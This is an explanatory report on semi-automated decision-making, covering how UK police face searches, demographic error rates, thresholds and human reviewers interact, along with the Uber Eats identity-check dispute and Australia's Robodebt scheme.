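# Semi-automated decisions: how human reviewers correct algorithmic errors, and why fully automated systems miss them

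## What a semi-automated decision is, and how a face search works

In a semi-automated decision, an algorithm proposes an answer and a person can change the outcome before it takes effect. For example, a social worker uses a computed risk score to help decide whether a family gets a visit, a radiologist reads a scan with the software's suggested diagnosis beside it, and police officers consider photographs that face recognition software has picked out as resembling a suspect. A fully automated decision takes effect without a person judging the case first. The algorithm need not involve AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, includes systems that follow fixed rules in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), its briefing on human oversight.

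The reviewer is the person who checks the proposal in a single case. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change the proposal, whether or not the reviewer is right. The EDPS cautions that adding a person does not by itself produce better decisions, although public bodies often present the reviewer as the safeguard against algorithmic error. Much depends on where in the process the review takes place.

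### Three places for a person

In the strictest arrangement, a person must approve each case before it takes effect. In a looser one, a person watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong, as the driver of a partly self-driving car does. This works only if the driver has time to react. In a third, people set the rules beforehand and check the totals afterwards, without judging individual cases. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, came close to this in 2020, when it used an algorithm to standardise school grades according to each school's past results. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

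Every decision is semi-automated only if a person approves each case. If a person monitors the system and steps in at times, the decisions they stop to judge are semi-automated and the rest are fully automated. If people only set rules and check totals, every individual decision is fully automated, however carefully they set the rules.

The boundary is open to dispute. In the factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the UK Home Office states that the technology is "not automated decision making", because officers and trained operators decide whether and how to use a suggested match. The EDPS puts less weight on who formally decides. It considers a process in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Its example is a tool that Durham police introduced in 2017 to sort people into low, moderate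 and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool.

Frequent agreement proves little by itself, since a good reviewer of a good algorithm would also agree with it most of the time. What separates a working safeguard from a rubber stamp is what the reviewer does in the cases where the algorithm is wrong. So it makes sense to define a semi-automated decision by the reviewer's power to change the outcome, and to treat the use of that power as something to measure. (The law draws its own lines.)

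### A search of the Police National Database

The Police National Database pools records from all 43 police forces in England and Wales, from Police Scotland and from several other agencies. It has had a face search since 2013. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an accuracy test reports around 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million custody images, the photographs that police take of people they detain. About 16 million of those images are searchable, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025).

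A search begins with a probe image, a photograph of an unknown person, usually from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a doorbell camera or social media. Ideally, the person is facing the camera. An operator uploads the image, but in most parts of Scotland a supervisor has to approve the request first. Nobody records the requests that supervisors turn down.

The software finds the face and converts its features into a string of numbers, called a numerical template in a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. It then compares this template with the stored template of each custody image and produces a similarity score for each pair, which is the software's measure of how alike the two faces are. A high score does not always mean that the faces look alike to a person. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner gives the example of a probe image of an older, bald white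 man, for which the software may return a young black woman with a full head of hair.

Two settings determine what the operator sees next. One is the maximum number of candidates, the most similar faces that the search returns. The Police National Database shows up to 50. The other is the threshold, the score above which the system reports a possible match. With no threshold, the software returns a full list even when the police have never photographed the person in the probe image and every candidate is someone else. Thresholds are specific to each algorithm, so the 0.6 that some police forces use for live camera systems cannot be carried over to the database search, which uses different software.

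A specially trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye. Operators in Scotland are told to disregard the similarity scores and rely on their own judgement, so that the scores do not bias them. The commissioner found no procedure or standard to keep those judgements consistent across operators.

If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it again and weighs it alongside the evidence in the case. The match still counts as intelligence, not evidence. The Home Office requires investigators to seek corroboration through further enquiries before acting on it, for instance by establishing where the person was at the time. A false match therefore harms someone only if the operator and the officer both miss the error and the enquiries fail to reveal it, although the officer starts with a match that a trained colleague has already confirmed.

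Face searches produce possible matches much more often than confirmed ones. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites police inspectorate figures showing that UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74 percent returned at least one possible match. In Scotland, the commissioner found evidence of 57 positive matches in 3,813 searches of the national database in 2023–24. These figures cover different years and forces, so the gap between them isn't a rejection rate, but it gives an idea of how much sorting people have to do.

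### Searching a database and checking one identity

A passport gate also computes a similarity score, but it compares the traveller's face with only one stored photograph, that of the person the traveller claims to be. This is called one-to-one verification. A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner does the same, as the Home Office explains in a guide also titled *Police use of facial recognition*. A police search starts without a claimed identity and compares the face with every face in the gallery.

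The risk of a false match rises sharply with the number of comparisons. Suppose that two strangers have a one-in-a-million chance, *p*, of scoring above the threshold. An impostor at a passport gate then gets through once in a million attempts on average. In a search of *N* images, the chance that at least one stranger scores above the threshold is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, if the comparisons are independent. For a gallery of 180,000 images, that chance is about one in six. For 16 million images it is nearly certain, and the search would return 16 strangers on average. These figures are only a rough guide, because real comparisons are not independent and real databases hold several pictures of the same person. They still show why a threshold that is safe at a gate can be far too low for a national search.

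The errors also affect different people. A traveller whom the gate wrongly refuses is present and can complain. In a police search, the person at risk is someone whose old custody photograph is in the database and who probably does not know the search took place.

### Counting the errors

A false match occurs when the system reports two different people as the same person. A missed match occurs when the person is in the database but the search fails to return them.

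In a hypothetical set of 100 searches, the person in the probe image is in the database in 60 searches and absent in 40. The system returns the right person in 57 of the 60 and misses three, or 5 percent. In four of the other 40, it returns a stranger who scores above the threshold. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a candidate above the threshold, so here it is 4 out of 40, or 10 percent.

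FPIR differs from the chance that a reported match is wrong, which also depends on how many of the people searched for are in the database. In this example, the system reported someone in 61 searches, and four of those reports, about 7 percent, contained only strangers. If both error rates stay the same but only 20 of the 100 people are in the database, the system finds 19 of them and returns strangers for eight of the other 80, so eight of its 27 reports, about 30 percent, are wrong. Police running a real search do not know whether the person they want is in the database, so they cannot work out this figure from the error rates alone.

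Published error rates can mislead for a similar reason. POST reports that the Metropolitan Police's live system, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, ten of them false. It gives the false positive rate as 0.0003 percent. That must be a share of all the faces scanned, because ten out of 2,077 alerts is about 0.5 percent.

The best figures for the national database search come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec software that the database used. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

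| Threshold | Right person returned | FPIR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 finds nearly all the people whom the stricter setting missed, but it also returns a false candidate in a third of the searches that should have come back empty. The Home Office does not name the setting that police use, but says that it finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches. That suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower on the laboratory's scale. False matches occur at those settings, more often for some groups than for others. The real error rates are probably higher than those in the table, because the volunteers' photographs were generally good, whereas CCTV stills often are not, and the searchable part of the national database is roughly 90 times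 the size of the test gallery.

### Four results of a review

When a reviewer rules on an algorithm's proposal, there are four possible results. The counts in this table come from an invented example with 100 proposals, ten of them wrong.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm is right | Right answer accepted: 85 | Right answer wrongly overridden: 5 |
| Algorithm is wrong | Error missed: 3 | Error caught: 7 |

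The reviewer miss rate is how often a reviewer accepts the algorithm's answer when it is wrong, here 3 times out of 10. This reviewer catches the other 7 errors but wrongly overrides 5 correct answers, so the number of wrong decisions falls only from 10 to 8. With 8 wrong overrides, there would be 11 wrong decisions, one more than the algorithm makes alone. Review lowers the total only when reviewers catch more errors than they introduce. The total is not always the right measure, because making an innocent person a suspect is worse than losing a lead.

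Face searches fit this table with two complications. On a list of 50 candidates, almost everyone is a stranger, and the operator can dismiss many of them at a glance. A miss rate that included these easy rejections would be very low, but it would be a poor measure of how well the operator handles the few strangers who closely resemble the person in the probe image.

Reviewers are also limited to the candidates the system returns. Many of the custody images that Police Scotland took between 2019 and 2024 are too low in resolution for the face search to use. A suspect whose only photograph is among them will not appear on any candidate list, and the operator has no way to notice that the suspect is missing. Human review is therefore a check on false matches but does almost nothing about missed ones.

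### Case review and audit

Filling in the table of four results requires the right answers, which a reviewer at work does not know. Case review means checking one decision at a time. An audit measures error rates over many cases with known right answers, usually for each group separately. The rest of this report distinguishes between the two because case review finds errors in individual decisions and an audit finds patterns of error across many.

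An operator who notices that a candidate's ears are the wrong shape can reject the match and spare that person an investigation. But the operator cannot tell from this one error whether the software makes more such errors with one group than with another. If the software returns a stranger in 1 percent of searches for one group and 3 percent for another, an operator who handles 100 searches for each will see, on average, one false match in the first group and three in the second. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size, and the operator's tally would also omit any false matches accepted as genuine. Even with 3,914 searches for people outside the gallery, the National Physical Laboratory found that the differences between groups were too small to be statistically significant at a threshold of 0.85 and became clear only at 0.8.

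An audit can show that one group has a higher rate of false matches, but it cannot identify which candidate in a particular search is the wrong person. It protects people only after someone uses its results to change the threshold, the software or the reviewers' training.

An organisation can have people review matches without measuring errors. In Scotland a person checks every match, but the force's auditors do not examine face searches, and Police Scotland does not track how many matches are false or how many it misses. The commissioner concluded that nobody could assess the system's reliability or fairness without such data. The laboratory's test measured the algorithm in detail but did not cover corrections by operators. Neither source gives a reviewer miss rate.

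## Why face recognition makes more errors on some groups

Face recognition software produces more false matches in some groups because it gives different people in those groups higher similarity scores. If the software usually rates two young Black women as more alike than two middle-aged white men, it will mistake the women for each other more often, even though the score needed for a match is the same for everyone.

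The false match rate of a group *g* at a threshold *t* is the probability that two different people from the group score above the threshold:

FMR_g(t) = P(score > t | different people, group g)

Only the highest-scoring pairs of strangers produce false matches, so a small difference in scores between groups can have a large effect. Suppose strangers' scores follow a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same spread. In the first group, the threshold is 5.6 standard deviations above the average score, and about one pair in 100 million scores higher than that. In the second group, all scores are 0.4 standard deviations higher, so about one pair in 10 million scores above the threshold, ten times as many. Lowering the threshold to 4 standard deviations above the first group's average reduces the ratio to about five, but gives both groups over a thousand times more false matches. The ratio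 between groups therefore depends on the threshold, and raising the threshold can increase the ratio while making false matches rarer in both groups.

An operator could use a stricter threshold for the second group, but someone would first have to guess from the probe image whether the unknown person belongs to that group. With a stricter threshold, the system would also miss more people from that group who are in the database.

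### How database size multiplies the difference

The formula from the previous section for a search of *N* images turns each group's false match rate into an FPIR:

FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With 180,000 images, a false match rate of one in 100 million gives a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 0.18 percent, and a false match rate of one in 10 million gives about 1.8 percent. With 16 million images, roughly the searchable part of the Police National Database, the same two false match rates give FPIRs of about 15 percent and 80 percent. The ratio between the groups' FPIRs falls from ten to about five, because no rate can exceed 100 percent, but the gap grows from less than 2 percentage points to 65.

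The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and equally likely to produce a false match, but neither is true in real searches. The 180,000 custody images in the National Physical Laboratory's test gallery showed only about 116,000 people, and software that confuses someone with one photograph of a stranger will often confuse them with the stranger's other photographs. The risk also varies between comparisons. Most of the false candidates in the test had the same ethnicity and gender as the person in the probe image, so the number of similar people in the database matters more than its total size.

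### The test of the police software

The laboratory's October 2025 test of the Cognitec software measured error rates by group as well as the overall rates given in the previous section. The 401 volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets. The gallery held roughly 30,000 images for each combination of three ethnic groups and two genders.

| Group | FPIR at 0.70 | FPIR at 0.75 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.85 | Right person returned at 0.90 |
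| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% |

At 0.80, the software returned a stranger in 5.5 percent of searches for Black volunteers, 4.0 percent for Asian volunteers and 0.04 percent for white volunteers. Among Black volunteers, the rate was much higher for women (9.9 percent) than for men (0.4 percent). Among Asian volunteers, it was higher for men (5.3 percent) than for women (3.0 percent), but chance could explain that difference.

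At 0.80, the measured rate for Black volunteers is almost 140 times the rate for white volunteers, but this ratio is uncertain. One volunteer accounts for all the false matches in the white group, so the standard error of that group's rate is as large as the rate itself. One more white volunteer with a lookalike in the gallery could have halved the ratio. It is much more certain that a large gap exists. The difference at 0.80 is statistically significant, and at 0.75, where errors are common enough to measure reliably, Black volunteers still had about ten times the rate of white volunteers. At 0.70 the ratio was about four, but half of all searches for Black volunteers returned a stranger.

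The false-match rate also varied with age. At 0.80, it was 5.2 percent for volunteers aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 percent for those aged 42 and over. One possible reason for the difference is that the oldest band covers more than thirty years and the 21-to-29 band only nine, so an older volunteer had fewer people of about the same age in the gallery. The trade news site Biometric Update, in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, lists older people among the groups with higher error rates, but the laboratory found a lower false-match rate for them.

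At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned no strangers for any group, but it missed more matches, and these misses were also unequal. It failed to return the right person in about 2 percent of searches for Asian volunteers, 9 percent for white volunteers and 13 percent for Black volunteers. Black men had the highest rate, at 17 percent, although they had few false matches at 0.80.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, including nearly all the searches for Black men. But correct matches for Black men often scored below 0.90. A fixed threshold removes matches by score regardless of rank, so it can discard a correct match that the software ranked first.

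Human review would not necessarily even out these errors. If an operator rejected the same share of false candidates in every group, the ratio of error rates between groups would stay the same.

### The police raised the threshold, then lowered it

Police disagreed over the threshold. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, December 2025) draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council and reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

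The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 percent to 14 percent. The council's documents describe "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that convenience is a weak reason for overriding fundamental rights and that false matches also waste police time.

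Who was right depends on how many of the lost matches were correct, and the reported figures do not separate correct matches from false ones. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 percent of the correct matches. If the same were true of police searches, most of the lost matches would have been false. But CCTV stills often give low scores even for the right person, so the higher threshold probably removed many correct matches too. To find out, the police would have to check a sample of the lost matches against cases in which they later identified the person.

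The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold is now in use. The Home Office's published accuracy figure suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, which is consistent with the reported reversal.

The public found out about the bias late, when the Home Office published the test in December 2025. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament in a written answer, *Police* (2026), that the first draft findings dated from March 2024 and that ministers were first warned in October 2024. In the Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025), the elected commissioners who oversee police forces said they knew of no one the bias had harmed, but called this "more by luck than design".

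### Newer algorithms

The Cognitec version in the test dates from 2020. The Home Office plans to use an algorithm from another company, Idemia, in a new national matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers' photographs and almost the same gallery. Idemia's scores use a different scale from Cognitec's. The correct match always scored at least 3,981 when the right person was in the gallery, and no stranger scored above 3,051 when the right person was absent. Any threshold between those scores gave perfect results for every group.

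Outside that range, error rates still differed between groups. At a threshold of 2,010, the algorithm returned a stranger in 9.1 percent of searches for Black women and 3.2 percent for white women, although the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. At 7,727, it missed 7.5 percent of Black volunteers and 2.6 percent of Asian volunteers, a statistically significant difference. The algorithm avoids unequal errors only if there is a gap between the scores of strangers and those of correct matches, and the police set the threshold inside that gap.

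In real use, the gap between the scores of correct matches and lookalikes may close, because poor photographs lower the scores of correct matches and a larger database contains more lookalikes. The test produced no errors in 3,914 searches for people outside the gallery, but even if every search counted as an independent trial, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.08 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In a database of 16 million images, that upper limit would grow to between 6 and 7 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but 401 volunteers are too few to establish it. In November 2026, police inspectors still found that the search algorithm wrongly flagged ethnic minorities more often, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage.

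The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test of live face recognition that used recordings of the volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, and a watchlist of 180,000 images. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the system produced seven false alerts. Three volunteers set off all seven, and the group averages imply that one Black woman set off five of them. The independence assumption fails here because a few people with lookalikes on the watchlist can cause most of the errors.

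The laboratory rated the Corsight system equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. It also acknowledged that seven alerts are too few to reveal such differences. At a more lenient threshold of 40, where errors were common enough to compare, the false alert rate was 10.2 percent for Black women and 0.2 percent for white women.

The rating also depends on the size of the watchlist. At a threshold of 50, the laboratory expected a false alert rate for Black women of 0.27 percent with 18,000 images on the list and 0.027 percent with 1,800. Police guidance suggests a limit of 0.1 percent, so the laboratory rated the same algorithm inequitable with the longer list and equitable with the shorter one. A shorter list protects people by producing fewer false alerts, but it doesn't make the algorithm better at telling Black women apart.

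### International figures

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest tests by group. It measures one-to-one matching on more than a billion pairs of good photographs, each pair showing two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a policy report from the Federation of American Scientists, summarises NIST's figures from March 2025.

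The most accurate algorithm at that time wrongly matched about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. Averaged over the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for people aged 20 to 35. Missed matches varied much less between groups. More recent NIST data on somewhat different tasks show similar differences.

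These ratios also have weaknesses. Narrow groups such as West African women over 65 have fewer photographs, so their estimates are noisy, and dividing one noisy estimate by another gives an even noisier ratio. Region of birth is an imperfect stand-in for ethnicity. Cameras and lighting differ between countries. If a visa office filed one person's photograph under another name, the software might correctly recognise the person, but NIST would count a false match. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the federation that the ratio between racial groups is about 1.5 in practice. That is far below NIST's figures, but it comes from a conversation, not a published test.

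Some companies have reduced the differences between groups. The federation examined eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had lowered their ratios by region, sex and age, while SenseTime's had risen. Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over also fell, from 1.9 percent in 2018 to 0.5 percent in 2024, according to Biometric Update. The Home Office kept an old version in service, so the police search was more biased than it needed to be.

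*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study led by Joy Buolamwini, tested software that classifies faces as male or female and found that it did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Classifying gender is a different task from identifying a person, so the study's error rates do not measure how often a police search returns the wrong person. The study matters here mainly because it prompted NIST to begin publishing tests by demographic group in 2019.

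### What causes the difference

The Cognitec and Idemia tests used the same photographs and nearly the same gallery, so comparing them helps separate the possible causes. At a threshold where Cognitec's overall FPIR was 2.7 percent, its rates were 5.5 percent for Black volunteers and 0.04 percent for white volunteers. At a threshold where Idemia's overall FPIR was 2.0 percent, its rates were 2.4 percent for Black volunteers and 1.5 percent for white volunteers. The photographs and gallery alone cannot explain a gap that is much smaller with different software, so most of the Cognitec gap must come from how the company built its algorithm, including the data it used for training.

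Training data is the most familiar explanation. Developers train the software on pairs of photographs, adjusting it to give higher scores to pairs showing the same person and lower scores to pairs showing different people. If the data include few people from a group, the software has few examples from which to learn to tell them apart. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did better on white faces than on East Asian ones, while algorithms from East Asia did better on East Asian faces. This is good evidence that data matters, because both sets of algorithms would have done worse on East Asian faces if those faces were simply harder to recognise. Microsoft also greatly improved its gender classifier's results for Black women after *Gender Shades* by balancing its training data.

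Training software on equal numbers of faces from each group does not guarantee that it will be equally accurate for all of them. In some experiments, software trained on balanced data still did better on one sex or race, and sometimes less balanced data gave fairer results. Balance is also hard to define. One research collection contains equal numbers of white, Indian, Asian and African faces, but the Asian and Indian faces fill more of the frame, and "Asian" covers many populations. Commercial developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference between Cognitec and Idemia comes from data and how much from design.

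Poor image quality mainly increases missed matches, because a blurred or badly lit photograph looks less like the person's other photographs. Darker skin may need different lighting to show the structure of the face, so uncontrolled lighting can cause more missed matches for darker-skinned people. In the Corsight test, the system recognised 84 percent of the people on the watchlist on its worst filming day and 93 percent on its best, a slightly larger difference than between ethnic and gender groups. Poor images can also cause false matches, because a low-quality probe image may resemble a low-quality photograph of someone else. The Cognitec gap appeared even though the photographs were generally good. Some evidence suggests that differences between groups grow as images get harder to match, but researchers lack the large collections of CCTV images with known identities needed to measure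 this.

The make-up of the database also affects error rates, because a group with more images in it offers more potential lookalikes. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photos of members of the US Congress with a set of mugshots. The software falsely matched 28 members, disproportionately people of colour. Amazon objected that the mugshots might have overrepresented people of colour, and that the union had used the default threshold of 80 percent when Amazon recommended 99 percent for police work. The union replied that a default which produces such errors is dangerous. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), asks police forces to test routinely for bias from watchlists as well as from training data and the design of the technology.

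The National Physical Laboratory balanced its gallery by ethnicity and gender, so an uneven database cannot explain the British test results. In real use, however, an uneven database could change the results. In the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, about 69 percent of the people in the six groups it tested are white men and 1 percent are Black women. If 16 million custody images followed the same proportions, there would be about 370 times as many images of white men as in the test gallery, but only about five times as many of Black women. False candidates would become more common for both groups, but more so for white men, so the gap could be narrower than in the test.

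Finally, the mix of errors depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false candidate at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of searches for each group, 37 percent of these candidates were Black women and 4 percent were white men. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrests, the shares changed to 9 percent and 29 percent. It concluded that whom the police search for can affect the balance more than the algorithm's bias does. But the bias is still visible in the weighted figures, since Black women make up 9 percent of the false candidates and only 1 percent of the searches.

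## Why a fully automated system does not detect its own errors

To detect an error, a system must compare its answer with information that did not come from the same calculation. When a face search ranks the wrong person first, the software has usually worked as designed and returned the photograph with the highest score. A detective who learns that this person was in hospital on the day of the crime has evidence against the match. A fully automated system has no such evidence unless someone has given it a way to obtain it.

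Programs can catch some kinds of their own errors, and human reviewers who work only from the algorithm's data may repeat its mistakes.

### Confidence comes from the same calculation

Many systems attach a confidence level to each answer. In face recognition, this is usually the similarity score itself, sometimes converted into a probability. If the software gives photos of two different women a score of 0.99, that score both causes the false match and makes it look reliable.

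Developers can calibrate the scores by adjusting them until they match observed frequencies. In a calibrated system, 99 of every 100 pairs that score 0.99 show the same person. Calibration helps to predict the number of errors but not to find them, because the pair that shows two different people has the same score as the other 99.

Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of cases. Bayes' rule gives the odds that two photographs show the same person:

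odds after the comparison = odds before the comparison × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a given score occurs for two photographs of the same person than for photographs of two strangers. If developers calibrate the software on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, the odds of a match before the comparison are 1 to 1, so a score of 0.99 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. In a database of 16 million photographs with only one of the right person, the odds for any one photograph start at about 1 to 16 million, and the same score raises them only to about 1 to 160,000. Good search software produces much higher likelihood ratios than 99, but its scores need the same correction. The correction also depends on how likely the person is to be in the database, which the photographs do not show.

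Low confidence is still a useful warning. In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) tested two algorithms and asked people recruited online to judge the pairs of faces that the algorithms got wrong. Most of the errors that people could correct had calibrated scores close to 0.5, so an organisation could find many of them by sending the least certain cases to a reviewer.

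A system does not signal uncertainty when it is confident in a wrong answer, or about an object it has failed to detect. The EDPS cites a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot did not detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. The EDPS adds that a system may carry on even when it detects high uncertainty, because its designers may not have written the rule needed to hand control to a person.

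### Repeated checks at Uber Eats

Repeating a check adds little if the software tends to make the same error each time. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in England, lost access to his account in 2021. To stop people from using someone else's account, the app asked couriers for selfies and compared them with the photograph on file. Uber told him it had found continued mismatches.

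Several refusals in a row are weaker evidence against a courier than they seem, because each check involves the same face, the same software and the same stored photograph. If poor lighting in that photograph lowers the first score, it will probably lower the next two as well. If the software wrongly refuses a genuine courier 2 percent of the time, three independent checks would all refuse only eight genuine couriers in a million. These checks are not independent, so the actual number is probably higher.

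Whether a person reviewed Manjang's photographs remains in dispute. Uber said that its identity check includes human review and that automated face verification was not why he temporarily lost access. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, helped fund his discrimination claim. It was concerned that nobody had told him his account was being closed or given him a clear way to challenge the technology. The two sides settled in March 2024, so no tribunal ruled on the question. Answering it would require a record of who compared the photographs, when, and whether they had the power to restore the account.

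### Robodebt and the facts outside the data

Australia's Robodebt scheme often lacked the data that would have exposed an error. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used the scheme to reclaim welfare payments from people who seemed to have under-reported their wages. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. According to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system spread the income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, it inferred an overpayment.

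In an invented example, a woman earns $13,000 in the first half of the financial year, then loses her job and claims benefits in the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer reports that she worked there all year, so the system averages her earnings to $500 in each of the 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid $200 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. The system calculates a debt of $2,600, although she owes nothing.

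The annual total and the arithmetic in this example are both correct, so a program that checked them again would confirm the debt. The evidence against the debt is in payslips, bank statements and the employer's records, none of which the system has.

Before Robodebt, staff had looked for that evidence. The department found about 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigated the 20,000 or so highest-risk ones, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). The Royal Commission into the scheme later described these investigations in its report, which the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces at length. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient to check for a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to provide more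 specific payment records.

Under Robodebt, the department stopped using its legal powers to get records from employers and left recipients to disprove the debt. It expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, nearly 40 times as many as before. It left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online.

If a recipient did not reply, the system used the average. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact, so the department had reason to expect that it would calculate most debts from averages. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averages against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. Some had moved house and never received the letter. Others no longer had the evidence, because the reviews went back about five years and the department's website had advised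 people to keep payslips for six months.

The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averages alone. It had claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million. These totals from the court case are not an error rate, because averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady wages, and Glenn found that it sometimes worked in the recipient's favour.

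The Ombudsman's investigation shows how such a system can pass an inspection. In April 2017, Glenn was satisfied that the debts calculated by the department (DHS) were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". In one of his own cases, the online system calculated a debt of $4,386.09 for a woman he calls Ms C, who had worked casually for several employers while studying. After she supplied payslips and other evidence, a manual reassessment reduced the debt to $507.55. Both figures were accurate by Glenn's standard when the department produced them, so meeting that standard did not show that a debt was correct.

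The Ombudsman also lacked information. *Operation Myrtleford* (National Anti-Corruption Commission, March 2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. A human reviewer who depends on the organisation under review for information shares some of the weakness of a second run of the software.

### Errors that nobody records

The department could not judge the scheme by the complaints it received. Glenn reports that by the end of February 2017 complaints amounted to less than 1 percent of the letters sent. He thought that staff had resolved many people's problems by reassessing their debts without recording a complaint. If so, the count left out even some of the errors that staff corrected.

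Computer scientists call a more general form of this the selective labels problem. A label is the right answer to a past case. Developers need labels to measure a system's errors and to train it to make fewer. Labels are selective when the system's decisions determine which right answers people learn.

For example, when a passport gate refuses a genuine traveller, an officer examines the passport and finds the error. When the gate accepts an impostor, the impostor walks through and nobody learns of the error. Suppose that in one month a gate refuses 1,000 genuine travellers and accepts four impostors. The records will include the 1,000 errors but not the other four. A developer who tried to reduce the recorded errors would lower the threshold for a match, and the gate would then let in more impostors.

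In a fully automated police face search, officers might discover a missed match by identifying the person in another way, but the system would record a false match as a success. If it also stored the probe image as a new picture of the wrongly matched person, later searches would compare other people's faces with this mislabelled image.

Undetected errors make recorded error rates too low, often by an unknown amount. If 10 percent of matches are false but only one false match in 20 is discovered, the recorded error rate is 0.5 percent. A fall in that rate could mean that the software has improved or that fewer people are checking. To tell the difference, someone has to audit a random sample of the accepted matches, using other evidence to establish the right answers.

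### Good averages and bad results for a group

Even with every right answer known, an overall error rate can look reassuring while one group fares badly. Suppose a system makes errors in 0.1 percent of cases for 90 percent of the population and in 9.1 percent of cases for the other 10 percent. The overall rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%

The smaller group's risk is 91 times as high, and it suffers 91 percent of the errors.

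Tracking the overall error rate over time doesn't solve the problem. If the smaller group's share of cases fell from 10 percent to 5 percent, the overall rate would drop to 0.55 percent. The system would seem to have almost halved its errors, although nobody's risk of an error had changed.

The overall error rate of the police software in the previous section hid a similar gap between Black women and white volunteers.

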